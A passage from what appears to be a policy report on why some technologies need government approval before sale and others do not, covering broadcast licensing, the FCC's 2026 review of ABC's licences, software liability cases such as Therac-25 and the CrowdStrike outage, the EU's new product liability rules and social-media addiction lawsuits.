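The United States eventually adopted part of Coase's proposal. The FCC held its first licence auctions in July 1994, 67 years after the Radio Act. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, count 73 auctions, which sold 27,484 licences for $52.6bn, or about $1.9m each. By their rough estimate, competitive bidding had spared the country about $17bn in losses. But they stress that policy stopped well short of the property rights Coase wanted. An auction decides who gets a licence, but the winner still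 holds it from the government.

### Why a newspaper needs no permission

Printing once needed permission too. In late seventeenth-century England, a printer had to get an official licenser's consent before publishing a book or pamphlet. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, which moved print from the equivalent of premarket approval to liability. After that, anyone could print without asking, but a publisher who defamed somebody or offended the government could face a libel case.

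American law makes it very hard to return to requiring approval before publication. Lawyers call a licensing rule or court order that stops speech before publication a prior restraint. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down an order that had shut a Minneapolis newspaper for printing scandal. In 1971 it refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The protection also covers speech outside newspapers, and some courts have extended it to computer code.

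The usual argument for this rule is that readers can judge an article for themselves before a libel trial, but hardly anyone learns what they missed if a censor blocks it. Huber made a similar point about useful products that regulators keep off the market. Liability can also frighten publishers into silence, so the Supreme Court ruled in 1964 that a public official suing for libel must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

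Broadcasters get less free-speech protection than newspapers. In 1964 a small Pennsylvania station broadcast a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and the FCC told it to give Cook free time to reply. The station objected that this violated its freedom of speech, but in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. The Court reasoned that if 100 people want licences and there are only ten frequencies, nobody can have a constitutional right to a licence, and the few who get them have no right "to snuff out the free speech of others". Five years later the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a similar right of reply in newspapers.

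Coase said that licensing broadcasters was no different from having a federal commission choose who could publish a newspaper in each town. *An Economic Theory of Censorship* notes that economic critics of broadcast regulation likewise argue that scarcity does not set broadcasting apart from other media. *Regulating Broadcast Programming* (*Regulation*, 1995) objects that the government could not own the "spectrum", which is only a way of speaking about engineering.

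Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, had already given the best answer to Coase in 1926. He said that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, other people could start new ones, but they could not create new frequencies. That argument was strong when radio was the only way to speak to a whole city at once, but it is much weaker now that people can get news and video from cable and the internet.

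### Pressure through renewals

The Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programmes. But broadcasters depend on the FCC to renew their licences, which can expose them to political pressure. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate, remarked privately that the company had television licences to renew. Within months, groups that included some of Nixon's supporters challenged the renewal of the licences for its two Florida stations, but the company kept both.

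In the most serious recent case, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected in September 2025 to remarks by Jimmy Kimmel, a comedian on the Disney-owned network ABC. Carr said that companies could act on Kimmel "or there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead", according to the complaint that ABC (2026) later filed in court. ABC took Kimmel's show off the air the same day and brought it back the following week.

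In April 2026, a day after President Trump called for Kimmel's firing, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within 30 days, though their licences had years left to run. The agency had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A Federal Judge Blocks the FCC's Review of ABC's Licenses* (2026). The FCC was also investigating whether the talk show *The View* had broken a rule on equal time for political candidates, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*.

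The FCC gave a different reason for the early renewals: it was already investigating whether Disney's diversity policies were unlawful discrimination. It said its rules allowed it to require a station to apply for renewal early when that was "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation" (TV Technology, *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses*). When ABC sued in August, the agency argued that an injunction would "only hobble" the investigation (MediaPost, *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*).

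ABC was unlikely to lose its licences soon. According to an explainer on the FCC's website, taking away a licence involves public comments, a full hearing before an administrative judge, and an appeal to the commission and then the courts, with the burden of proof on the FCC throughout. But a threat can work even if the government would probably lose. If a company's stations are worth $5bn and it sees a 1% chance of losing them, the expected loss is $50m, far more than dropping one awkward interview would cost. Some people fear that reviewing AI models could give officials similar leverage.

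ABC's lawyers said the pressure changed its programmes, and NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports two of their examples. Kimmel's interview with a Democratic candidate for the Senate went on YouTube instead of television, and *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the November elections. ABC had an interest in making the harm look large, but both decisions are easy to check.

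On 25 November 2026 a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the early review. AliKhan found that the review was probably illegal retaliation for ABC's speech, and counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the network to lose its licences. The government argued that the court should wait because the FCC had not yet refused to renew any licence. AliKhan replied that the review itself was enough to intimidate "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

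The same administration has also fought with CNN, which reaches viewers by cable and has no broadcast licence to renew. NPR reports that the administration barred CNN's journalists from the White House, and that another judge ruled against the ban in October. Losing access makes reporting harder but does not threaten to take a channel off the air.

The ruling for ABC is preliminary and narrow, and the FCC says it is "wrong on the facts and wrong on the law". Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that ABC asked for an order against any formal or informal attempt to influence its programmes. Judge AliKhan refused because the network had not specified what threats it expected beyond the early renewals.

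## Software: decades with neither approval nor much liability

A television station needs a federal licence before it can broadcast, but anyone may release software that will run on millions of computers. For most of the industry's history, companies have also rarely had to pay for the damage when their software failed. Huber's theory that the law screens new risks and tolerates old ones predicts that software would need approval, because companies were building a market for it in the 1970s, when Congress was writing approval rules for pesticides and medical devices.

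### Why victims seldom win

Most buyers of software accept a licence that limits the damages they can claim. In 1993 the construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. Because of a bug, the bid was $1.95m too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. But its licence, printed on the disk envelopes and in the manuals, limited damages to the price of the software. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court enforced the limit, although Mortenson said it had never seen the terms.

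These licences bind only the people who accept them. Courts are also reluctant to let a seller of consumer goods exclude damages for physical injury, but they usually let businesses agree to bear their own financial losses.

The economic loss rule can also block a negligence claim by someone who never accepted the licence, if the harm is purely financial. After hackers stole the details of at least 45 million payment cards from the retailer TJX, the banks that had issued the cards sued it for protecting its computers carelessly. They argued that the card data was their property and that the theft had made it worthless. A federal appeals court rejected the negligence claim because the hackers had not physically destroyed anything (*In re TJX*, 2009).

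A person who suffers a physical injury can sue in tort, but strict liability applies only to products, and courts have long doubted whether code is one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after they relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, but suggested in passing that software might be different if it failed to do what it was designed to do. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), however, another appeals court held that a formula for predicting which defendants were safe to release before trial was not a product. A murder victim's family had sued because the alleged killer had been released partly on the basis of the formula. A victim can still claim negligence, but then has to show what a careful programmer would have done differently.

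Websites have a further defence. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel because it screened what people posted. Congress worried that this would discourage companies from removing offensive material, so Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prohibits treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

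Kenneth Zeran brought the first important test case. An unknown person had posted his telephone number on America Online (AOL) in advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had told the company about the posts. Courts have typically dismissed lawsuits over social media early for the same reason, according to The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial*.

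The rulings that treat code as speech hinder approval requirements more than lawsuits. In the 1990s the government controlled encryption software as it controlled weapons, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program online. A federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) that the licence requirement was a prior restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in the meantime. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

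That protection is only partial. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against a website distributing a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but reasoned that the order addressed what the program did when run. A law requiring approval of dangerous software might survive on the same reasoning, though it would be easier to defend if it covered selling or operating the software rather than publishing the code.

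### Why few people asked for approval

The legal barriers do not explain why Congress never set up an agency to approve software. One reason is that most software failures cause losses of time or money, so there was no equivalent of the elixir deaths. Under Shavell's theory, many of these losses would call for regulation because they are small, widely spread and hard to trace, but people rarely ask the government to act over something like a lost afternoon's work.

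Software also changes much faster than a drug. If officials took 60 days to review each version, a company that updated its product weekly would write eight more versions before officials cleared the first. They might learn little about the ninth version from tests of the first, and some of the delayed updates would fix security holes that criminals were already using.

Releasing software early is less risky because the company can repair it remotely. A carmaker has to persuade owners to bring in their vehicles for a recall, whereas a software company can send a correction overnight. The correction works only if customers install it. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many organisations had not applied it, and the attack disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England.

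Anyone with a computer can write software, which makes a licensing requirement hard to enforce. An agency could have monitored the few companies that built nuclear reactors, but not everyone who wrote programs. Linus Torvalds, a Finnish student, released the first version of the Linux operating system in 1991 and soon made it free for anyone to copy or change. He had no sales revenue to pay for tests or damages.

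In the 1990s the American government also decided to favour release without permission. The Clinton administration's *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* (1997) said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. Congress went further and limited liability for a foreseeable defect in many older programs, which stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. The Y2K Act of 1999 gave companies up to 90 days to respond to a complaint and fix the problem before a customer could sue, and it wrote the economic loss rule into federal law for these cases. The act did not apply to personal injury claims.

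### The case for release without permission

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at George Mason University, gave this approach its best-known defence in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that the law should let people try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. In his view, society learns by trial and error, so a government that blocks every product with a frightening worst case also stops people from learning by using those products. He pointed out that American companies came to dominate the internet while European companies, which faced stricter data rules, did not.

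The comparison with Europe gives Thierer's argument some support, but American companies also had more venture capital and a large market with one language. A more serious difficulty is that he relied on contracts, lawsuits and consumer protection law to deal with harm after release, when licence terms and the economic loss rule had blocked many lawsuits over software. Users therefore often got neither the protection of approval nor the compensation he considered a better alternative.

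The computer scientist Ross Anderson explained the consequences in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). The first company to win a large share of a software market is hard to displace, because customers want the program that everyone else uses. Companies therefore have a financial reason to release early and add security later. Suppose an extra month of testing would cost a company $2m and save its million customers $10 each. If buyers cannot see the difference and the licence rules out damages, the company has little reason to do the testing, even though it would save customers $10m in total.

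Anderson's evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was wrong. British banks could put the burden of proof on the customer, who could seldom meet it. He found that American banks suffered much less fraud although they spent less on security, because they spent the money more carefully. The comparison involves only a few countries, but it comes close to directly testing what happens when the party that controls a computer system does not pay for its failures.

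*The Economic Impacts of Inadequate Infrastructure for Software Testing* (2002), published by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimated that software errors cost $59.5bn a year, more than half of it borne by users, and that better testing could feasibly save about $22bn. The total is rough because the researchers surveyed only two parts of the economy and extrapolated to the rest. More than half of the cost would have remained even with better testing, which suggests that much of it was not worth avoiding.

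### When software goes into a regulated product

The same code can need approval if a company puts it in a medical device or an aircraft, as Boeing did with the MCAS software on the 737 MAX. An earlier case showed that an agency used to checking hardware can badly misjudge software.

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine for treating cancer with radiation. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner documented six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, at least three of them fatal. The machine could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it moved a metal target into the path of an electron beam about 100 times stronger. Earlier models had physical safety devices to keep the strong beam from reaching a patient directly, but the Therac-25 relied mostly on software.

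In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds. The software applied the correction to only some of its settings, so the machine fired the strong beam without the target in place. It then displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless error messages and pressed a key to continue, which gave the patient a second dose. The patient died five months later.

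The FDA had cleared the Therac-25 through its shortcut for devices similar to older ones. The related Therac-20 had the same bug, but its physical safety devices had kept it from hurting anyone, so the similarity hid the danger. The manufacturer had estimated in its safety analysis that the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy was one in 100 billion, without any good basis for the figure.

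The FDA now reviews software that diagnoses or treats disease even when it isn't part of a machine. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye damage and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial with 900 patients, the software correctly identified 87% of people with the condition and 90% of those without it. Congress has exempted software for general wellness, office work and some kinds of advice to doctors, so whether software needs review depends on what its maker says it is for.

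Frequent updates have proved less of an obstacle to approval than they seemed. A 2022 law lets a company include a plan for future changes in its application to the FDA. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This works best when the company can say in advance what it will change and how it will test the result.

### Who could recover after the CrowdStrike outage

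On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which businesses use to detect attacks. The update made Falcon look for a 21st piece of input when there were only 20, which crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but because it could update software everywhere at once, more than 8 million machines had already failed. Many could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

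Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and claimed more than $500m in losses. Its lawsuit alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer, an allegation that would count heavily against a drug company. In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, let Delta try to prove gross negligence (The Star, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She also allowed a claim that CrowdStrike had entered Delta's computers without permission, because Delta said it had opted out of automatic updates.

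Delta may still recover very little. Its 2022 contract with CrowdStrike limits damages and excludes indirect losses, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the cap to keep any award to single-digit millions, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Even $9m would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta's gross negligence claim matters so much because courts often refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence. Delta withdrew its product liability claim before the ruling. Ellerbe was also not persuaded by Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule, and observed that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have agreed to avoid it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

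This result has a reasonable defence. Delta could have negotiated a higher cap, paid more for the software, or bought insurance. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also said Delta recovered slowly because its computer systems were old and it had refused help. A supplier that had to cover every customer's lost business might have to charge far more or leave the market.

Stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its licence terms could not stop them from suing. They wanted compensation for hotels, new flights and lost wages, and one also reported anxiety and chest pains. But in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas dismissed their case under the Airline Deregulation Act, which stops states from regulating airlines' prices, routes or services. The judge reasoned that if CrowdStrike had to pay, security companies would change what they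 did for airlines and charge them more, so state tort law would in effect regulate air travel. Passengers hurt by the way someone flies or maintains an aircraft can still sue.

A law Congress passed to deregulate airlines thus protected a software company from liability. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), and the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case (Chiem 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Delta's customers have done slightly better against the airline. A federal judge let them revive some of their claims in January 2026 (Caulder 2026, *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*).

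CrowdStrike's shareholders also sued, saying the company had hidden its poor testing from them. A judge dismissed that case in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, though they may amend their complaint (Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage*, 2026). Some losses may have been settled privately. United Airlines' insurer is refusing to cover the outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

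Customers did not punish CrowdStrike much either. By March 2025 its chief executive was telling analysts about a "comeback story", and the company had kept beating its quarterly forecasts.

### Europe makes software a product

In 2024 the European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which removes several of these barriers for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether the customer downloads it, uses it online or buys it inside a machine. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop outside a commercial activity, so a student in Torvalds's position would not be liable under it.

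Liability under the directive is strict, and a company cannot use a licence to avoid it. A company can also be liable for failing to supply a security update its product needed. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim can instead show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. A court may then presume the defect or the causal link unless the company disproves it. This would help victims who cannot read the code or get access to it.

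The directive would still do little for most victims of an outage like CrowdStrike's. Only individuals can claim, which excludes Delta. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but a passenger whose only loss is a hotel bill gets nothing. A patient injured because a hospital's computers crashed would have a much better case, and the supplier could not use its contract with the hospital as a defence.

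Companies also keep a defence against liability for dangers that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member countries can remove this defence. For software, that time includes the period when the maker still controls updates, so a company cannot ignore what researchers learn after the first sale.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on makers of connected products and software that apply before anyone sues. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. From 11 December 2027, their products must also meet security requirements, and they must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15m or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

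Most companies will assess their own products under the Act, much as American carmakers do, but independent assessors must check some of the more sensitive products, such as firewalls. Europe has therefore chosen standards and self-certification for most software, although it requires approval for a car's design.

### American juries and addictive design

In the United States, the change has come from lawyers who found claims that Section 230 does not block. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, saying it encouraged reckless driving. Their sons had died in a car that reached 123 miles an hour. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because it concerned Snap's own design and did not depend on what any user had posted.

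Thousands of families have since used this approach to argue that social media companies made their products addictive to children. The first case to reach a verdict concerned a 20-year-old Californian known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and the court told jurors to ignore the content she had watched. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The jury awarded $3m in compensation and $3m in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

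Meta blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. But she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The verdict does not settle how often social media harms teenagers, since the jury heard about only one person and two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed with the rest.

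Both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). They can argue that design and content are hard to separate, because an endless feed would not be addictive if the videos were dull. That argument is stronger for the feed than for notifications that wake a child at night. If the appeal court accepts it for all of these features, Section 230 could defeat many of the remaining cases.

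The $6m award is tiny for companies worth trillions of dollars, but the same California proceeding contains more than 3,000 cases, and $6m for each would come to more than $18bn. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375m for breaking state law, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*.

In August 2026, days into another trial, Meta agreed to pay state and territorial governments up to $17.1bn. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Texas made a separate deal for over $1bn. The main settlement will generally limit teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and data. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix,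 2026) reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the settlement does not cover infinite scroll.

A regulator might write rules like these, but they came from a lawsuit and bind only Meta. About $5bn of the payment depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, Meta's own limits will also become stricter. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. This fits Stigler's theory of regulation, since a company that has to restrict its teenage users would rather its competitors did too.

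Other companies have mostly avoided juries since March. Snap settled with two teenagers on 2 November 2026, just before their trial was due to open, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done the same. The court had chosen their case to test what thousands of similar claims might be worth. In *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial*, Bansal (2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. Settlements set no precedent, so a company designing a new app still has little guidance about which features a court would consider negligent.

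## What the approved technologies had in common

A company needs permission to sell a sleeping pill or a weedkiller, or to run a reactor, but not to release an app. The table compares ten cases on nine features that might explain the difference. Some entries are rough judgments, and some of the events happened long after the law was passed. For example, Congress first required licences for private reactors in 1954, 32 years before the Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson attributes about 35 early deaths and some 4,000 projected cancer deaths to that accident.

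| | Worst single event | Can victims trace the harm? | Can firms pay? | Valid test before sale? | Stable unit? | Number of firms | Can firms recall it? | Triggering disaster? | Industry's position | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Over 10,000 birth defects (thalidomide) | Sometimes | Usually | Yes: animal tests, later controlled trials | Yes | Many | Yes | Yes: 1901, 1937, 1961 | Tried to weaken the 1938 law | Approval with compulsory tests |
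| Supplements | At least 37 deaths (tryptophan, 1989) | Seldom | Varies | Possible, but not required | Mostly | Many | Yes | No | Fought approval | Sale without approval |
| Pesticides | Mostly slow harm, as to wildlife | Seldom | Usually | Yes, for poisoning and residues | Yes | Moderate | Stocks, but not residues | No | Supported the early laws | Approval with compulsory tests |
| Industrial chemicals | Thousands of deaths (Bhopal gas leak, 1984) | Seldom, except after a sudden leak | Not always | Yes, but costly for thousands of substances | Yes | Many | Stocks, but not pollution | Kepone, which the law did not cover | Fought approval in the 1970s | Notice from 1976, approval from 2016 |
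| American cars | A few deaths per crash | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most crash hazards | Yes, within a model | Few | Yes, slowly | No | Resisted until 1966 | Self-certification |
| European cars | A few deaths per crash | Yes | Yes | Yes, for most crash hazards | Yes, within a model | Few | Yes, slowly | No | Gained one approval for many countries | Type approval |
| Aircraft | Hundreds of deaths per crash | Yes | Not in the 1920s | Mostly | Yes, within a design | Few makers | Yes, by grounding | No civilian one | Asked for licensing | Type approval and licences |
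| Reactors | Thousands of projected deaths (Chernobyl) | Early deaths only | No | For parts, not the worst accident | Partly | Few | Can shut down, cannot undo a leak | No | Accepted licensing | Licences to build and operate |
| Broadcasting | Stations drowning each other out | Yes | Usually | For interference, not for good service | Frequency, but not programmes | Hundreds | Yes, by going off the air | No | Established stations gained | Renewable licence |
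| Software | 8 million crashed computers (CrowdStrike) | Often, but contracts limit claims | Large ones can | Partly | No | Anyone can write it | Yes, by update | No | Gained from free release | Mostly neither approval nor much liability |

### Danger and the technology itself

Danger alone does not determine which products need approval before sale. Cars do not need it, although an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is about 100 a day, roughly as many as Elixir Sulfanilamide killed in two months. Deaths that come all at once seem to count for more, which would help explain why aircraft and reactors need approval. But no single accident led to the approval requirement for pesticides, and radio stations need licences although their programmes cause no deaths.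 Congress licensed stations to share out frequencies and, on some accounts, to gain influence over broadcasters, so safety was not the only motive for requiring approval.

The nature of the technology can't be the whole explanation either. *Common questions and misconceptions about dietary supplements and the industry* recounts that before 1994 the FDA tended to treat supplement ingredients as food additives, which need approval. Congress then voted unanimously to take supplements out of that system. A capsule that officials might have kept off the market in 1993 could go on sale in 1995 with the same contents. The number of products has since grown nearly twentyfold, according to the FDA's *Information for Consumers on Using Dietary Supplements*. Similarly, a company can certify its own car brakes for sale in Chicago but needs an authority's approval to sell the same brakes in Munich.

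Huber gives another example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates many of the same kinds of poison as the FDA but does so by setting standards. In the late 1970s OSHA tried to shift the burden of proof to employers, who would have had to show that any workplace exposure to a chemical that caused cancer in animals was safe. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court held that OSHA had to show a significant risk. The FDA, by contrast, can refuse a food additive because nobody has proved it safe. This difference in the burden of proof came more from the agencies' statutes than from the chemistry.

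### Where the other explanations fail

Huber's theory, that the law screens new risks and tolerates old ones, explains exemptions better than it explains which industries need approval. Food law treats natural foods most leniently and new additives most strictly, with an intermediate category for substances that scientists already considered safe in the late 1950s. The law was similarly lenient toward older pesticides and industrial chemicals. But the theory predicts that software, which was new, would have needed approval, and it does not predict that European cars would, since they were already familiar when type approval became compulsory.

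Reversibility is a worse explanation, because companies can withdraw medicines and supplements equally fast, yet only medicines need approval. Collingridge's defenders could reply that reversibility should mean whether anyone can undo the harm, since withdrawing thalidomide did nothing for children already born. That would explain why medicines need approval, but not why industrial chemicals needed none until 2016, even though some stay in soil and water for decades.

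Shavell's theory explains why reactors need approval, since their owners could not pay for the worst accident, and why pesticides do, since their victims can seldom tell who harmed them. It also explains why American cars need approval for their exhaust but not their brakes. Industrial chemicals fit less well, because their victims also struggle to tell who harmed them, yet for forty years Congress subjected the chemicals only to a notice system. European carmakers need approval even though they can pay and their victims can identify them. Even where the theory shows that lawsuits are inadequate, it may not show whether standards or approval should replace them.

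Software doesn't fit several of the other economic theories well. Kolstad and his co-authors thought that new harms and unpredictable courts called for a minimum standard, but for decades software had neither a general standard nor much liability. Glaeser and Shleifer expected regulators to take over when companies grew too powerful for the courts, and some software companies are now worth trillions of dollars. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggested that a regulator's certificate could protect useful products from mistaken verdicts. Software companies got much of that protection from their contracts and from Section 230, without needing a regulator's approval.

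Henry and his colleagues would recommend requiring approval, with little or no liability, when a product mostly benefits people other than its maker. Linux is such a product, since anyone can copy it for free, but it got weak liability without needing approval. Most of these models describe what a sensible government would do, so the mismatch may be due more to how governments act than to flaws in the models.

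Disasters led to approval laws for medicines but for few other technologies. Pesticides, European cars, civil aircraft, reactors and broadcasting all came under approval or licensing without a catastrophe prompting the law. A disaster can also fail to produce an approval law. In 1989 contaminated supplements of tryptophan, an amino acid people took for sleep and depression, killed at least 37 Americans and made more than 1,500 ill, yet five years later Congress made supplements easier to sell. Even for medicines, the elixir deaths of 1937 did not start the debate. Ballentine notes that Congress had settled most of its disagreements before the bill stalled. A disaster seems most likely to lead to an approval law when a bill is already pending.

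The industry's position matches the outcome in more rows of the table than any other factor. Aircraft companies asked for licensing, nuclear companies accepted it, and pesticide makers accepted registration while its requirements were still light. American carmakers, chemical companies and supplement makers resisted, and Congress gave them weaker rules. Medicines are the clearest exception, because drug companies fought the 1938 bill and lost.

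This only partly supports Stigler's view that established companies wanted protection from newcomers. Huber saw some merit in a related suggestion by the economist Robert Crandall, that America's older industrial states favoured strict rules for new sources of pollution to hold back the newer industrial states. But the aircraft companies also wanted passengers to stop being afraid, which is closer to the argument of Carpenter and colleagues that buyers trust an approved product more. The match is also partly circular, since companies fight hardest where approval would cost them most, and whatever makes approval expensive for a company may also deter legislators.

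### Whether Europe is simply more cautious

Europeans have not always worried more about risk than Americans, according to the political scientist David Vogel, so that worry may not explain Europe's rules for cars. *The Politics of Precaution*, his 2012 article in The Regulatory Review, summarises his book's argument that American health, safety and environmental rules were generally stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that the positions then reversed. His examples of stricter American rules included pesticides, chemicals, car emissions and the approval of new drugs. Later, Europe restricted genetically modified crops, banned hormones in beef and adopted the REACH chemicals rules, while the United States did much less.

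Vogel gave three connected reasons. Europeans had become more alarmed about risks than Americans. American politicians had split along party lines over regulation, while European conservatives often supported it. American courts and officials increasingly demanded proof that a danger was real, while Europe became more willing to act under uncertainty after several failures that people blamed on lax rules.

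Vogel may have picked cases that fitted his argument, and he acknowledged in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States* how hard it was to generalise about thousands of decisions over four decades. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing risks at random. They collected nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks, removed duplicates and unsuitable items, and drew 100 of the remaining 2,878. They then compared European and American rules for each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell.

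On average, neither Europe nor the United States was stricter over the whole period. They were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks, although 12 of those were ties only because the researchers found no information. On another 20, the difference never changed direction, and on 12 it went back and forth. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14. Only five risks showed the complete reversal that Vogel described, and one reversed the other way.

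The average moved slightly towards Europe after about 1990, rising by 0.12 between the first five years and the last five. A complete reversal changes the score for one risk by two points, and so the average of 100 risks by 0.02, which makes the rise equivalent to six reversals. The average rose by only 0.06 when the researchers gave more weight to the scores they were surest of. Changes this small could easily be due to chance.

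The same group published a version of the study in a 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*, and defended it two years later, after Vogel had replied that he was interested only in important risks that businesses caused. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, counted at least 80 such risks in their sample, and the five reversals made up only 6% of them. They added that tobacco and fine particles in the air kill more people than almost anything Vogel examined, and that American rules on both had become stricter relative to Europe's. They also doubted his third reason, because American presidents began requiring agencies to weigh costs and benefits a decade or more before 1990, and the European Union adopted a similar practice from 2001.

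The random sample is the better guide to regulation as a whole. But it gives a ban on a trivial hazard the same weight as a ban on a deadly one, and it covers only the law as written, so it doesn't measure enforcement. It may also miss differences in approval, because the researchers normally recorded a tie when the two sides used different methods, such as a fixed limit and a tax. Type approval and self-certification of the same brakes could therefore have scored zero, even though that is the difference this report tries to explain.

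Vogel and his critics agree that no fixed national attitude to risk explains the record, since the same countries were strict about some things and lax about others. Cars support this view, because Europe began its common system of type approval in 1970, when by Vogel's account American rules were usually stricter. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, had already tried five kinds of explanation, including political systems, legal systems and protection of local industry, and found that none was enough. Wiener and colleagues attribute most of the differences to particular crises and the institutions that dealt with them. That explanation fits the ten cases in the table fairly well but is little help in predicting new ones.

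### Wanting approval and being able to run it

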